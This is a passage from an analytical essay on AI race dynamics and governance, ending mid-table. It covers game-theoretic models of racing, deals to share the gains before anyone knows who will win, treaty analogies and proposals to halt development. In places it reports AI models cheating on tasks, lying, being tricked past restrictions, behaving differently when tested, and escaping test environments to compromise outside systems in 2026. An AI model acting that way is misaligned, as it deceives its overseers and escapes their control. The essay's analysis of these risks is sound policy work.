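Greater danger can even speed up the AI race if each side believes that it is the more careful one. Suppose a state thinks that its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. Deploying first then seems to reduce everyone's risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 when *D* is 100. That cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy a system of any positive value. If the rival also thinks its own system is safer, both sides have a seemingly responsible reason to hurry. If they agreed on whose system was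 safer, the side with the less safe system would have a reason to hold back. If that side gave its own system a 70% chance of being aligned and its rival's 80%, its threshold for deploying would rise from 12.5 to 28.6.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and that a limited disaster, or warning shot, would not slow the race by itself. He proposes changing the payoffs instead. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states together. A forfeitable deposit of twice *D* would do the same, but Tan acknowledges that nobody could post one that large, because *D* is the cost of global ruin.

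### Whether one side's restraint lowers the risk

The cancellation depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Tan also assumes that longer safety research makes alignment more likely, so both states would be safer if both waited. But neither state can bring this about alone, and his comparison leaves out the case where neither deploys.

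Allowing for some chance that the rival will also wait reverses the effect of greater danger. Suppose a state counts the outcome in which neither deploys as zero. If *V* is 30 and *D* is 100, the state does better by waiting if the chance that its rival will wait is above 70%. If *D* is 1,000, a chance of just over 7% is enough. The size of the disaster can therefore be decisive for a state that is only fairly sure its rival will deploy, although it has no effect on one that is certain.

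In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint lowers the risk even when the rival is certain to race. If one of two equal states pauses, it may still win, and its win would be safe. At the lower level of uncertainty, pausing reduces the overall chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. If the rival has already paused, pausing too reduces it from 12% to zero. How bad a disaster would be therefore always affects the decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's restraint lowers the risk directly, but restraint by a firm that is level with its rival lowers it only if the rival responds.

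A model of three laboratories lies between these cases. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each laboratory creates a third of the danger, so a laboratory that restrains itself removes only part of the risk and shares the benefit with its competitors. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the chance of catastrophe over this period is 75% at full speed. In the model, racing laboratories complete the period in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

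Gan also separates two reasons for racing, the competition for the prize and each laboratory's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. Competition accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. These percentages are averages over the order in which Gan removes the two causes, and they depend on inputs that nobody has measured. But they suggest that making a laboratory bear the full cost of the danger would leave much of the pressure to race in place.

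If one laboratory adopts the coordinated speed alone, its competitors slow down only part of the way. Economists found a similar response in another model, described in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In that model, firms race when the market for AGI is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. But a company that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

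Tan's assumption fits best at the end of a race, when two rivals have systems ready to deploy and neither can delay the other. Earlier, a leader's restraint can slow rivals who depend on copying it and leave time for them to respond. Tan accepts that if monitoring shows a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can again weigh the full harm of a disaster. In the example, it would then wait until *V* reached 37.5 instead of 12.5. But he expects the same monitoring to set off a sprint once it shows that a rival is close.

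### Danger as a known quantity

All three models assume that the rivals know how large the danger is and agree on it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know how the hazard depends on the gap between capability and safety, Roussel and colleagues' states know that racing carries a 15% risk, and Tan's states know the chance that a system is aligned. Tan says that neither this chance nor the harm a disaster would cause can be observed in practice.

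Fudenberg and Koh note in their earlier paper that a known hazard is equivalent to a danger threshold whose position nobody knows, though everybody knows the odds of where it lies. The students in most of the laboratory games had the same kind of information. These models therefore cannot predict what rivals will do when they have no agreed odds, and the models' boundaries may be misleading even when rivals share the same doubts.

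For example, suppose Fudenberg and Koh's two firms both think that the constant hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 12%. The average is 7%, which is above the 5% at which pacing becomes the better joint path. But racing forever would be worth 14.3 at a hazard of 2% and 5.9 at 12%, for an average of 10.1, slightly more than the 10 from pacing. A high hazard usually brings disaster early, so in most futures where a long race turns out well, the hazard was low. Unlike in the worked example with risks of 5% and 20%, shared uncertainty here favors racing even though the average hazard is high enough to justify pacing.

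Disagreement would be worse. If one firm were sure the hazard was 2% and the other were sure it was 12%, the first would value racing at 14.3 and refuse to pace. The second would then have to decide whether to slow down alone.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also see the safe level, which no real developer can. Suppose two firms agree to advance by 0.5 units a year because they believe safety is improving at that rate, but it is improving at only 0.4. After five years they would be half a unit above the safe level and would have to halt for 15 months for safety to catch up. They would have kept their agreement perfectly, with no way of knowing about the gap until something went wrong.

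Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who does not know how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1% and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. In an illustrative scenario, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without new safety knowledge. Reducing the risk that far would take at least 17.2 months, even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety research. Development can last 30 months in total, so no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

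A regulator who wanted to guarantee both promises would need a reliable lower bound on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Amodei argues that today's models have made such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but points out that it does not give a regulator that lower bound. Higher productivity might also not be enough, because the laboratory needs computing power to develop the model as well.

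## Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty about who would win gives rivals a clearer reason for restraint than uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, which may make them more careful or less. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, states were more willing to pause when luck had more influence on the result. The idea predates the debate about AI. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades that people agree on a rule more easily when they cannot foresee whom it will favour.

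### The veil of uncertainty

Writing about constitutions in 1985, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that uncertainty makes agreement on rules "more rather than less likely", because people then prefer fair rules (quoted in Kolstad 2003, *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*).

The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to treaties. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states agree on some cross-border problems but not on others that look similar. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he distinguished the veil of uncertainty from the philosopher John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance. People behind Rawls's veil do not know their own roles in society, which can only happen in a thought experiment. Young's negotiators know their roles but find it hard to predict how an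 arrangement will affect their interests over time.

Negotiators can make it harder to predict whom a deal will hurt by choosing rules that are general and last a long time. A one-year ban on training any model larger than today's largest would clearly hurt whichever developer was about to start one. It is harder to predict whom a twenty-year rule would hurt if it required any developer to stop when its model fails a safety test, because any developer's model might fail.

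In practice, people can often predict well enough whom a deal will favor. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Magna Carta Club*, using evidence from the US Constitution, that most constitutional rules lock in existing political advantages. American AI developers would quickly notice which proposals preserved their lead over Chinese developers.

### Splitting the prize at even odds

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the most detailed case for an early bargain. In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Both believe that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and that each is equally likely to get it. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would keep one. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

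The gamble is worth 5,000.5 units on average, almost the same as the 5,000 that the agreement guarantees. But Forethought assumes that both governments care about orders of magnitude, so going from 1,000 units to 10,000 is worth as much to them as going from 10 to 100. The utility of an amount is then its logarithm to base 10. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each government would therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 to the gamble, and the agreement's 5,000 has a utility of about 3.7.

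If the United States has a chance *p* of winning, the gamble has a utility of 4*p* for it, so it would accept no less than 10 to the power 4*p* units in a deal. China would accept no less than 10 to the power 4(1 − *p*) units. The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives its minimum.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Gain from a deal |
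|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split suits both governments as long as the United States' chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the favourite would rather gamble than take 5,000 units. An uneven deal is still possible, but with a 99% chance of winning, the United States would demand at least 91% of the total.

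Waiting for news reduces the gain on average. If the odds are even today and a year of research will show that one side has a 90% chance of winning, the gain will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side it is. The average gain also falls when the odds start out uneven. Suppose the American chance is 80% today and next year will be either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. The gain would then be 9,577 or 3,689, an average of 6,633, compared with 8,409 today. The possibility of good news for the laggard cannot offset this loss, because rational governments' estimate today already averages the estimates they might hold tomorrow.

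The United States, as the leader, may still want to wait. If the two governments always divided the gain equally, it would end up with 5,789 units by settling today and an average of 6,670 by settling next year. Forethought replies that China can offer better terms now. In this example, both would rather settle today for 6,670 and 3,330 units, the shares they would expect from waiting, than wait and risk getting less.

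This also shows that delay wastes none of the 10,000 units if the two governments eventually reach a deal. They lose only their insurance against bad terms. The greater danger is that one side will win, or become certain to win, before they sign anything.

### Confident leaders and leaders who like risk

The deal is attractive because Forethought assumes a strong dislike of risk. Other attitudes give very different results with the same prizes:

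| Attitude to risk | Guaranteed amount as good as an even gamble | Most confident a side can be of winning and still accept an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious (utility is the logarithm of resources) | 100 | 92% |
| Mildly cautious (the square root) | 2,550 | 70% |
| Neutral (the number of units) | 5,000.5 | Just under 50% |
| Likes risk (the square) | 7,071 | 25% |

Two very cautious leaders could each be 90% sure of winning, though they can't both be right, and still prefer an even split. Two mildly cautious leaders would refuse an even split if each was more than 70% sure of winning, and if they were equally confident, no other split would satisfy both. Leaders who are neutral about risk have nothing to gain from a deal even when they agree on the odds.

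It is hard to know which row describes a real government. A leader who mainly wants his country to be safe and rich may see little difference between 5,000 units and 10,000, while one who wants to impose an ideology on the whole world may care about every unit.

A bold leader can still strike a deal with a cautious one, but the terms will favour the bold leader. If one side likes risk and the other is very cautious, both will accept any split that gives the bold side between 7,071 and 9,900 units. Leaders therefore have a reason to appear bolder than they are, and two cautious leaders who both pretend to be bold may fail to reach a deal that both want.

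### Drexler's case against betting on victory

Eric Drexler, who writes about the strategic effects of advanced technology, thinks no government can have good grounds for confidence that it will win an AI race. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he argues that experts disagree even about what current systems can do, and that new methods keep upsetting predictions based on computing power. As AI takes over more AI research, progress becomes faster and its direction harder to foresee. Governments also do not know what their rivals have stolen. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation exposed in 2023, had spent years inside critical American infrastructure.

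Even a real lead in AI might not bring victory, because weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. A government that aims for dominance therefore risks a great deal on a contest whose odds it cannot assess.

Drexler also thinks that the end of this uncertainty could itself be dangerous, because a side that saw itself losing might turn to extreme measures. He mentions a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy data centres for hundreds of kilometres. In Forethought's arithmetic, a power with a 1% chance of winning would settle for little more than one unit. If it could threaten such an attack, it could bargain for more, and the leader would have more to lose by waiting until it was sure of victory.

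Drexler recommends small steps that leave each side's current strategic position intact, rather than one grand bargain. Governments could start by cooperating on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses of AI, which should benefit all of them whatever happens later. Inspectors could then confirm that a rival was keeping to agreed limits without learning how its systems worked. Eventually, governments could move from offensive weapons to defensive ones, possibly after an initial arms race.

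Drexler's argument shows at most that leaders should be unsure, and many may be confident anyway. He warns that even officials within one government see the uncertainties differently, and that what one country considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. A confident leader would be more likely to take the first steps he proposes than to accept a bargain over the whole future, because those steps would require giving up almost nothing, which also means they would do little to slow a race.

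### After the veil lifts

Once one side has won, it no longer needs the insurance that the deal provided. One reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the shorter version of the argument, objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals. Forethought accepts that reputational damage and ordinary sanctions would not stop a state that could dominate everyone by reneging.

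In this example, a small deterrent might be enough if the loser could provide one. Keeping all 10,000 units instead of 5,000 raises the winner's utility only from 3.7 to 4. If breaking the deal carried an 8% risk of ending up with one unit, a very cautious winner would share. But if the winner has a decisive advantage, the loser by definition can't create even that risk.

Signing can still be worthwhile for a government that intends to keep its word, even if it doubts that its rival will. If each side is equally likely to win, a very cautious government does better by signing if it thinks the rival is at least 8% likely to share after winning. It gives up little by promising half of a huge prize, and gains a lot if the rival keeps the same promise. The 8% figure assumes that the deal does not reduce the government's own chance of winning. If honouring the deal cut that chance from 50% to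 25%, the government would need to think the rival at least 39% likely to share.

Forethought considers several ways to keep a winner from breaking its promise. One is for the two powers to grow in proportion, so that neither gains a decisive advantage, and to retaliate against small breaches. This would work only if each could see the other's capabilities, no single breach could be decisive, and both cared enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty served a similar purpose by limiting missile defences, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other. Forethought concedes that states might be able to build up the key AI technologies in secret.

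Each power could also install AI systems that would retaliate against a breach, or even damage their own country if it broke the deal. More ambitiously, the powers could jointly build a military force controlled by AI systems designed to enforce the terms. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. All of these measures require aligned AI, and the powers would have to trust that AI before using it to make one another safe.

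A less demanding option is to agree for, say, 20 years at a time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which arguably let its members sign without knowing what the continent's resources were worth. But whichever power was stronger when an AI deal came up for renewal would demand better terms, and both might race to be that power. A short deal also weakens the veil of uncertainty, because governments can foresee their position in five years better than in fifty.

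Early signatories may also not understand what they are giving up. Forethought suggests that early deals could include a clause voiding them if a later review, perhaps by a future AI model, finds that one party seriously misjudged the terms given what it could have known at the time. Such a clause could protect private individuals from exploitation, but in a deal between great powers it would also give the winner a respectable excuse to leave.

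### Treaties signed before or after the facts are known

Young suggested that states agree on environmental treaties more easily before they know who will gain and who will lose. The economist Richard Cooper studied the history of international agreements on infectious disease and concluded the opposite, that states cooperate only once they have largely resolved the uncertainty. Kolstad points out that governments have also responded to the same uncertainty in opposite ways. In 2001 President George W. Bush cited incomplete science as a reason to oppose the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, while the European Commission acknowledged the uncertainties and called for urgent action.

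The two scholars may have been right about different things. Young was mainly concerned with uncertainty about how gains and losses would be distributed. Cooper was writing about governments that disagreed about how a disease spread, and therefore about whether a joint measure would work. Kolstad also cites Frankel and Rockett's study of ten models of the world economy, which found that governments that coordinated their policies using the wrong model could end up worse off than with no agreement.

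Some formal models support Young. Na and Shin (1998) considered three countries that knew the total benefit of a treaty but not how it would be divided. All three joined if they decided before finding out, but at most two joined if they decided afterwards. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, warn that this result depends on having only three countries, because no more than three would ever join in a model of that kind.

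Kolstad and Ulph instead model any number of countries, all unsure how much damage pollution does. Each country either pollutes or abates, and treaty members choose what is best for them as a group. Suppose there are 20 countries. Polluting gives a country 1 unit of benefit but does either 0.11 or 0.55 units of damage, with equal probability, to every country, including itself.

A country outside the treaty always pollutes, because it gains more than it loses. Members abate only if there are enough of them for the benefits they give one another to exceed the cost. That takes ten members if the damage is 0.11, two if it is 0.55, and four if they act on the average of 0.33. No larger treaty is stable, because any member could leave while the others carried on abating. The model then gives these results:

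| When countries learn the damage | Treaty members | Total gain compared with no treaty |
|---|---|---|
| After they have joined and acted | 4 | 22.4 |
| Before they decide whether to join | 10 or 2, an average of 6 | 16 |
| After joining, but before they decide whether to abate | 2 | 10 |

Learning before signing raises average membership but reduces the total gain, because the large treaty forms when pollution does little harm and the small one forms when it does a lot. Learning after joining but before acting is usually worse still, although a ten-member treaty can also be stable in that case if pollution is at least 82% likely to do little harm. That treaty would bring a larger gain than countries could expect under either of the other two arrangements.

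Governments fund climate research partly in the hope of better policy, and Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, find it intriguing that learning could have such a negative effect. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion*, say the effect arises in treaties that countries join voluntarily and have strong incentives to free-ride on. In a treaty between two powers, neither can leave and rely on other members to keep cutting emissions. When Kolstad and Ulph's model has only two countries, both join whether or not they have learned how large the damage will be, as long as it is high enough to make joint abatement worthwhile. The warning about learning is therefore more relevant to a pact among many states or companies than to one between Washington and Beijing.

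Kolstad also compares uncertainty about damage that is the same for every country with uncertainty about which countries will suffer more. In his model, both have the same effect on how many countries join. But he notes that countries in the model can commit only once, before they learn anything, so it cannot test Young's advice to sign early instead of late.

### Not knowing who wins and not knowing whether everyone loses

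The argument for early deals is that they insure both sides, but two parties can insure each other only if disaster is unlikely to strike both at once. In Forethought's example, exactly one power loses, so a promise to share protects both. If a misaligned superintelligence destroyed both countries, neither would have anything to share. Two governments that were completely unsure who would win could therefore agree to split the prize evenly and still face the full risk of misalignment, which is the risk that makes coordination on AI necessary.

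Sharing the prize can reduce that risk indirectly by removing much of the reason to race. In the earlier example, at a 5% risk of disaster, a side expects 0.70 from racing alone and 0.40 from a joint pause, so it races. If the winner had to give half the prize to the loser, racing alone would be worth only 0.225, and a joint pause would be better. Racing alone would beat a joint pause only if the risk were below about 1.8%. Tan's proposal to guarantee the follower a share of the prize relies on the same effect.

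If the two sides agreed to share the prize equally, both would prefer a joint pause even if one put the danger at 5% and the other at 20%. The more worried side would also have no need to race in self-defence, because it would receive half the prize whoever won. A government that put the danger at 0.12%, as the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration did, would still race, because it would value half of an early and almost safe prize more than a pause.

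All of this depends on the winner sharing. A side that expected to win the race and keep everything would again expect 0.70. Inspectors can check a promise to pause while both sides can still respond to a breach, but they could not check whether a winner kept its promise to share until after it had won, when the loser could no longer respond.

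## Calls to stop until AI is shown to be safe

A promise to share the gains from advanced AI is useless if nobody can control the system that produces them. Some scientists and campaigners therefore want developers to stop, and to start again only once someone has shown that advanced AI is safe. The parties could stop without first agreeing on how large the danger is or when it will arrive, but they would have to agree on the conditions for starting again. Three well-known proposals differ widely on those conditions.

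### How each stop would end

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories wanted every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols should ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

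The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where courts do not attach a number to it. A regulator who took it to mean 95% confidence would approve a system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The letter's footnote cites an even looser precedent, an international principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks.

The letter did not require this standard to be met before the pause ended. If six months passed without any protocols, the laboratories could resume training and still have done what the signatories asked. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Institute admitted that the work would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would channel political will. It also suggested judging a model's power by the computation used to train it, but proposed no figure.

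People with very different expectations of AI could sign because the pause was short and its purpose broad. The signatories included Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to have a modest effect over decades, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will ever fully control a superintelligence. The heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, were among the first 1,100 names (Kahn, 2023).

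No pause followed. A year later, the Institute's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. Governments responded with other measures. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries promised at a British summit to cooperate, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, now runs xAI and has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. A player in a coordination game who expects the others to race would reason the same way.

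The Institute's second attempt, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, had no time limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025, with signatories as different as the Duke of Sussex and Steve Bannon. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't specify who would decide when either condition is met.

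The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the lack of detail about how a moratorium would work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Aguirre has since made a demand much like Ball's of the world leaders who called for restraint at the United Nations in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed their calls for pacing but asked for practical solutions.

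In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies alignment and AI governance, fill in some of the missing detail about how the prohibition could work in practice. Their draft would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would also forbid keeping more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

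The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because they would steadily weaken a limit on computation alone during a long halt. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 243 times as many operations to train today.

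The researchers leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate. They suggest a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. The US and Chinese governments would have to judge together whether these conditions had been met. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that could amend the agreement only by consensus, so either could keep the halt in place.

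| Proposal | What would stop | Who would certify safety | The test | If nobody meets the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Independent outside experts | Protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | The pause can end after six months anyway |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | The prohibition continues |
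| Draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | The United States and China, by consensus | Left open, with suggested conditions | The halt continues, with a review every three years |

A permanent ban on superintelligence would remove the need to certify that it is safe. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would impose such a ban and create a cabinet department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban would also give up any benefits of a safe superintelligence, if anyone can build one.

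### What "safe" could mean

A developer who calls a model safe may mean only that it behaved well in tests. Tests can rule out common failures but provide little evidence about rare ones. If a model completes *n* randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million flawless tests. At that rate, a system that handled a billion tasks a day could fail a thousand times a day. That would be tolerable if the failures were spelling mistakes, but not if they were attacks on a power grid.

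This calculation also holds only if the tests resemble the system's later work. A capable system might recognise a test and behave differently in it, or have opportunities after release that no tester could offer. The draft's researchers argue that nobody can say with certainty how today's models would act in situations unlike their training.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs already have to make one in some countries. The easiest argument for an AI model is that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a model is capable enough to cause one, the developer has to argue that it won't try, which requires a theory of how training shapes a model's goals. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and rival governments may disagree about that as much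 as they do about the danger itself.

Mathematical proof would give more certainty, but about a narrower set of properties. Programmers have proved that certain small, critical programs do exactly what their specifications require. But a proof covers only what the specification covers, and nobody has written one for "does not harm humanity" that a computer could check. A developer might prove that a model cannot send data outside its building, but that proof would not show whether the model's advice to the people inside is honest.

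Public consent is a separate requirement from safety, because people can approve of a dangerous system or reject a harmless one. When the Future of Life Institute launched the 2025 statement, it argued for requiring consent on the grounds that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". It also published a poll of American adults. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, gives the result as 64% in favour of the Institute's position and 5% in favour of the status quo. An American majority could not consent on behalf of people in China or Kenya, who would share the risk.

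Requiring scientific consensus still leaves a choice among these meanings, because scientists would first have to agree on what kind of evidence should persuade them. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the sceptics wanted demonstrations and distrusted long theoretical arguments. They might accept a good record in tests, while the concerned group would probably ask why that record should hold for a stronger system. A "broad" consensus also has to be defined with a number. If it required nine in ten researchers to put the chance of disaster at 1% or less, the field would be far from it, because only about a quarter did so in the December 2024 survey that Hanania reproduces.

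### Whether anyone can solve alignment

How long a conditional halt would last depends on whether alignment is solvable, and how soon. Yampolskiy argues that it will never be completely solved. In his view, people cannot predict everything a more intelligent system will do or follow a full explanation of its reasoning, so they cannot verify that they control it.

The premise is plausible, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion. A weak chess player who cannot predict a strong program's moves can still predict that it will win. Safety likewise depends on predicting whether outcomes will be acceptable, which may be possible without predicting each step. Even if nobody can reduce the risk to zero, people may still be able to make it small.

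Some writers have used the theory of computation to try to prove that AI cannot be shown to be safe. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. In outline, they suppose that a perfect checker could tell whether any program would harm people. Someone could then take any harmless program and add an instruction to do something harmful after it finishes. The combined program would do harm only if the original program stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether the original stops. Since Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, the perfect checker cannot exist.

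The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every program anyone could write. A regulator needs answers only about the systems that developers want to build, and can refuse permission whenever the checker can't reach an answer. Programmers already use tools that reject some harmless programs in order to exclude certain kinds of error. The proof leaves open whether somebody could design a particular superintelligence so that people could check it.

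The researchers behind the draft agreement think alignment is probably a difficult technical problem, though they do not claim it is impossible. Nobody can be sure how difficult it is, but they think companies are not on course to solve it before they build superintelligence. Instead of writing a model's behaviour as code, developers use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick models into ignoring their restrictions, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. The researchers argue that if companies cannot solve these problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones that a superintelligence would raise.

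The researchers' examples come from models of 2025 and earlier, and a company may leave a fault in a product because it does little commercial harm. But their most important claim does not depend on these examples. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

Others expect ordinary engineering to be enough to make AI safe, as it was for aircraft and power stations, which engineers improved by studying what went wrong. Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small is close to this view. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computing with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, holds a similar view.

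The three laureates drew different lessons from incidents in 2026 in which models got out of badly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio joined scientists from 34 countries in demanding independent oversight and that advanced models initially be isolated from outside networks. LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk.

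The incidents do little to settle this dispute, because both sides could have expected them. Suppose that escapes like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if alignment is very hard, and a 70% chance if it is an ordinary engineering problem, since new industries are often careless about security. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then raise the probability of the first only from 50% to 56%. Escapes from environments that LeCun considered secure would be much stronger evidence for the first view. A long period without escapes would show that people could contain the models of the time, but not that the models were aligned.

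The same events may still help the parties agree on better isolation, which is the natural remedy for an engineering failure and also what the 400 scientists want. Two governments could adopt a common containment standard even if they disagreed about whether alignment is solvable, but that disagreement would prevent them from agreeing on when a halt should end.

The engineers' best hope for keeping a halt short is that AI will do much of the alignment research. Amodei's claim that today's models have already made safety research far more productive supports this hope. The draft's researchers answer that early systems with roughly human abilities may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and that systems strong enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build. AI with abilities between these two levels may be both useful and safe, but the researchers think it would be irresponsible to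 count on that. Today's productivity gains don't refute them, since the gains may be on the easier problems.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a general argument for delay when nobody knows whether a problem is solvable. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as building on a wilderness. Even if the project's expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, a planner may do better to wait, because new information might show that the project is a mistake. Building now removes the chance to use that information. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value", and it exists even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

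The figures from the earlier example of two rivals can illustrate this if a single authority now decides for everyone. A safe superintelligence is worth 1, a disaster is worth −5, and never building is worth 0. If the chance of disaster is 10%, building now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. The authority should therefore build if the only alternative is never building.

Suppose the authority could instead halt for ten years, which would reduce the value of everything that happened afterwards, good or bad, by a fifth. If research during the halt was certain to reveal whether the system was safe, the authority would build in the 90% of cases where it was, and the halt would be worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If the research revealed nothing, the halt would be worth only 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, which is less than the 0.4 from building immediately. Waiting is the better choice if research would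 expose more than 20% of the fatal flaws. It would be more valuable if research also repaired the flaws it found.

The result also depends on whether people could recover from a failure. If they could switch off a misaligned system after losing only 0.1, building now would be worth 0.89, and the authority should do so and learn from any mistake. Aviation became safe in roughly this way, because engineers investigated crashes and there were always other aircraft and engineers left.

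Delaying a halt can also close off choices. The draft argues that governments should not wait to begin one, because chips will spread and become harder to track, and states may build secret facilities that could undermine an agreement. It acknowledges that a halt has downsides, including lost benefits from AI and monitoring powers that a government could abuse. If those powers proved impossible to take back, the halt would also be irreversible, and the same argument would count against it.

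### Learning by building

Some developers reply that a halt would teach little, because people can learn to align stronger models only by building them. If that were true, waiting would have almost no option value. The draft's researchers partly concede this when they say that the hardest problems will appear only in very capable systems.

Researchers would still have plenty to study during a halt, because the draft would let people keep using existing models and training new ones below the limit, and no one has yet explained why today's models behave as they do. But the draft would hinder some useful work. Training runs in the monitored range, above 10²² operations, could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new method for making models safer would need official approval before anyone tried it at that scale.

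Whether to build a stronger model to learn from it depends on how much researchers would learn and how dangerous the model would be. Suppose that a ten-year halt, spent working on existing models, would expose half of the fatal flaws in a later superintelligence. With the same numbers as before, the halt is worth 0.52. Suppose also that building an intermediate model now would expose 80% of the flaws with no delay, but might itself cause a disaster. Building it would be the better choice if the risk of that disaster was less than about 4.8%.

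A developer would have to estimate this risk before building the model, using the same immature science that the model was supposed to improve. The developer might also need more than one step. Ten steps, each with a 4% risk, would carry a 34% chance of disaster in total, although each looked justified by itself. The reply is therefore persuasive for models whose failures people could survive and correct, but not at the stage that most worries the draft's researchers, when people might be unable to recover from the first failure.

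### Agreeing on the danger and disagreeing about the halt

Beliefs about solvability can divide people who agree completely about the danger:

| Chance of disaster if built now | Share of fatal flaws that a ten-year halt would expose | Value of building now | Value of halting, then building if research finds no flaw | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
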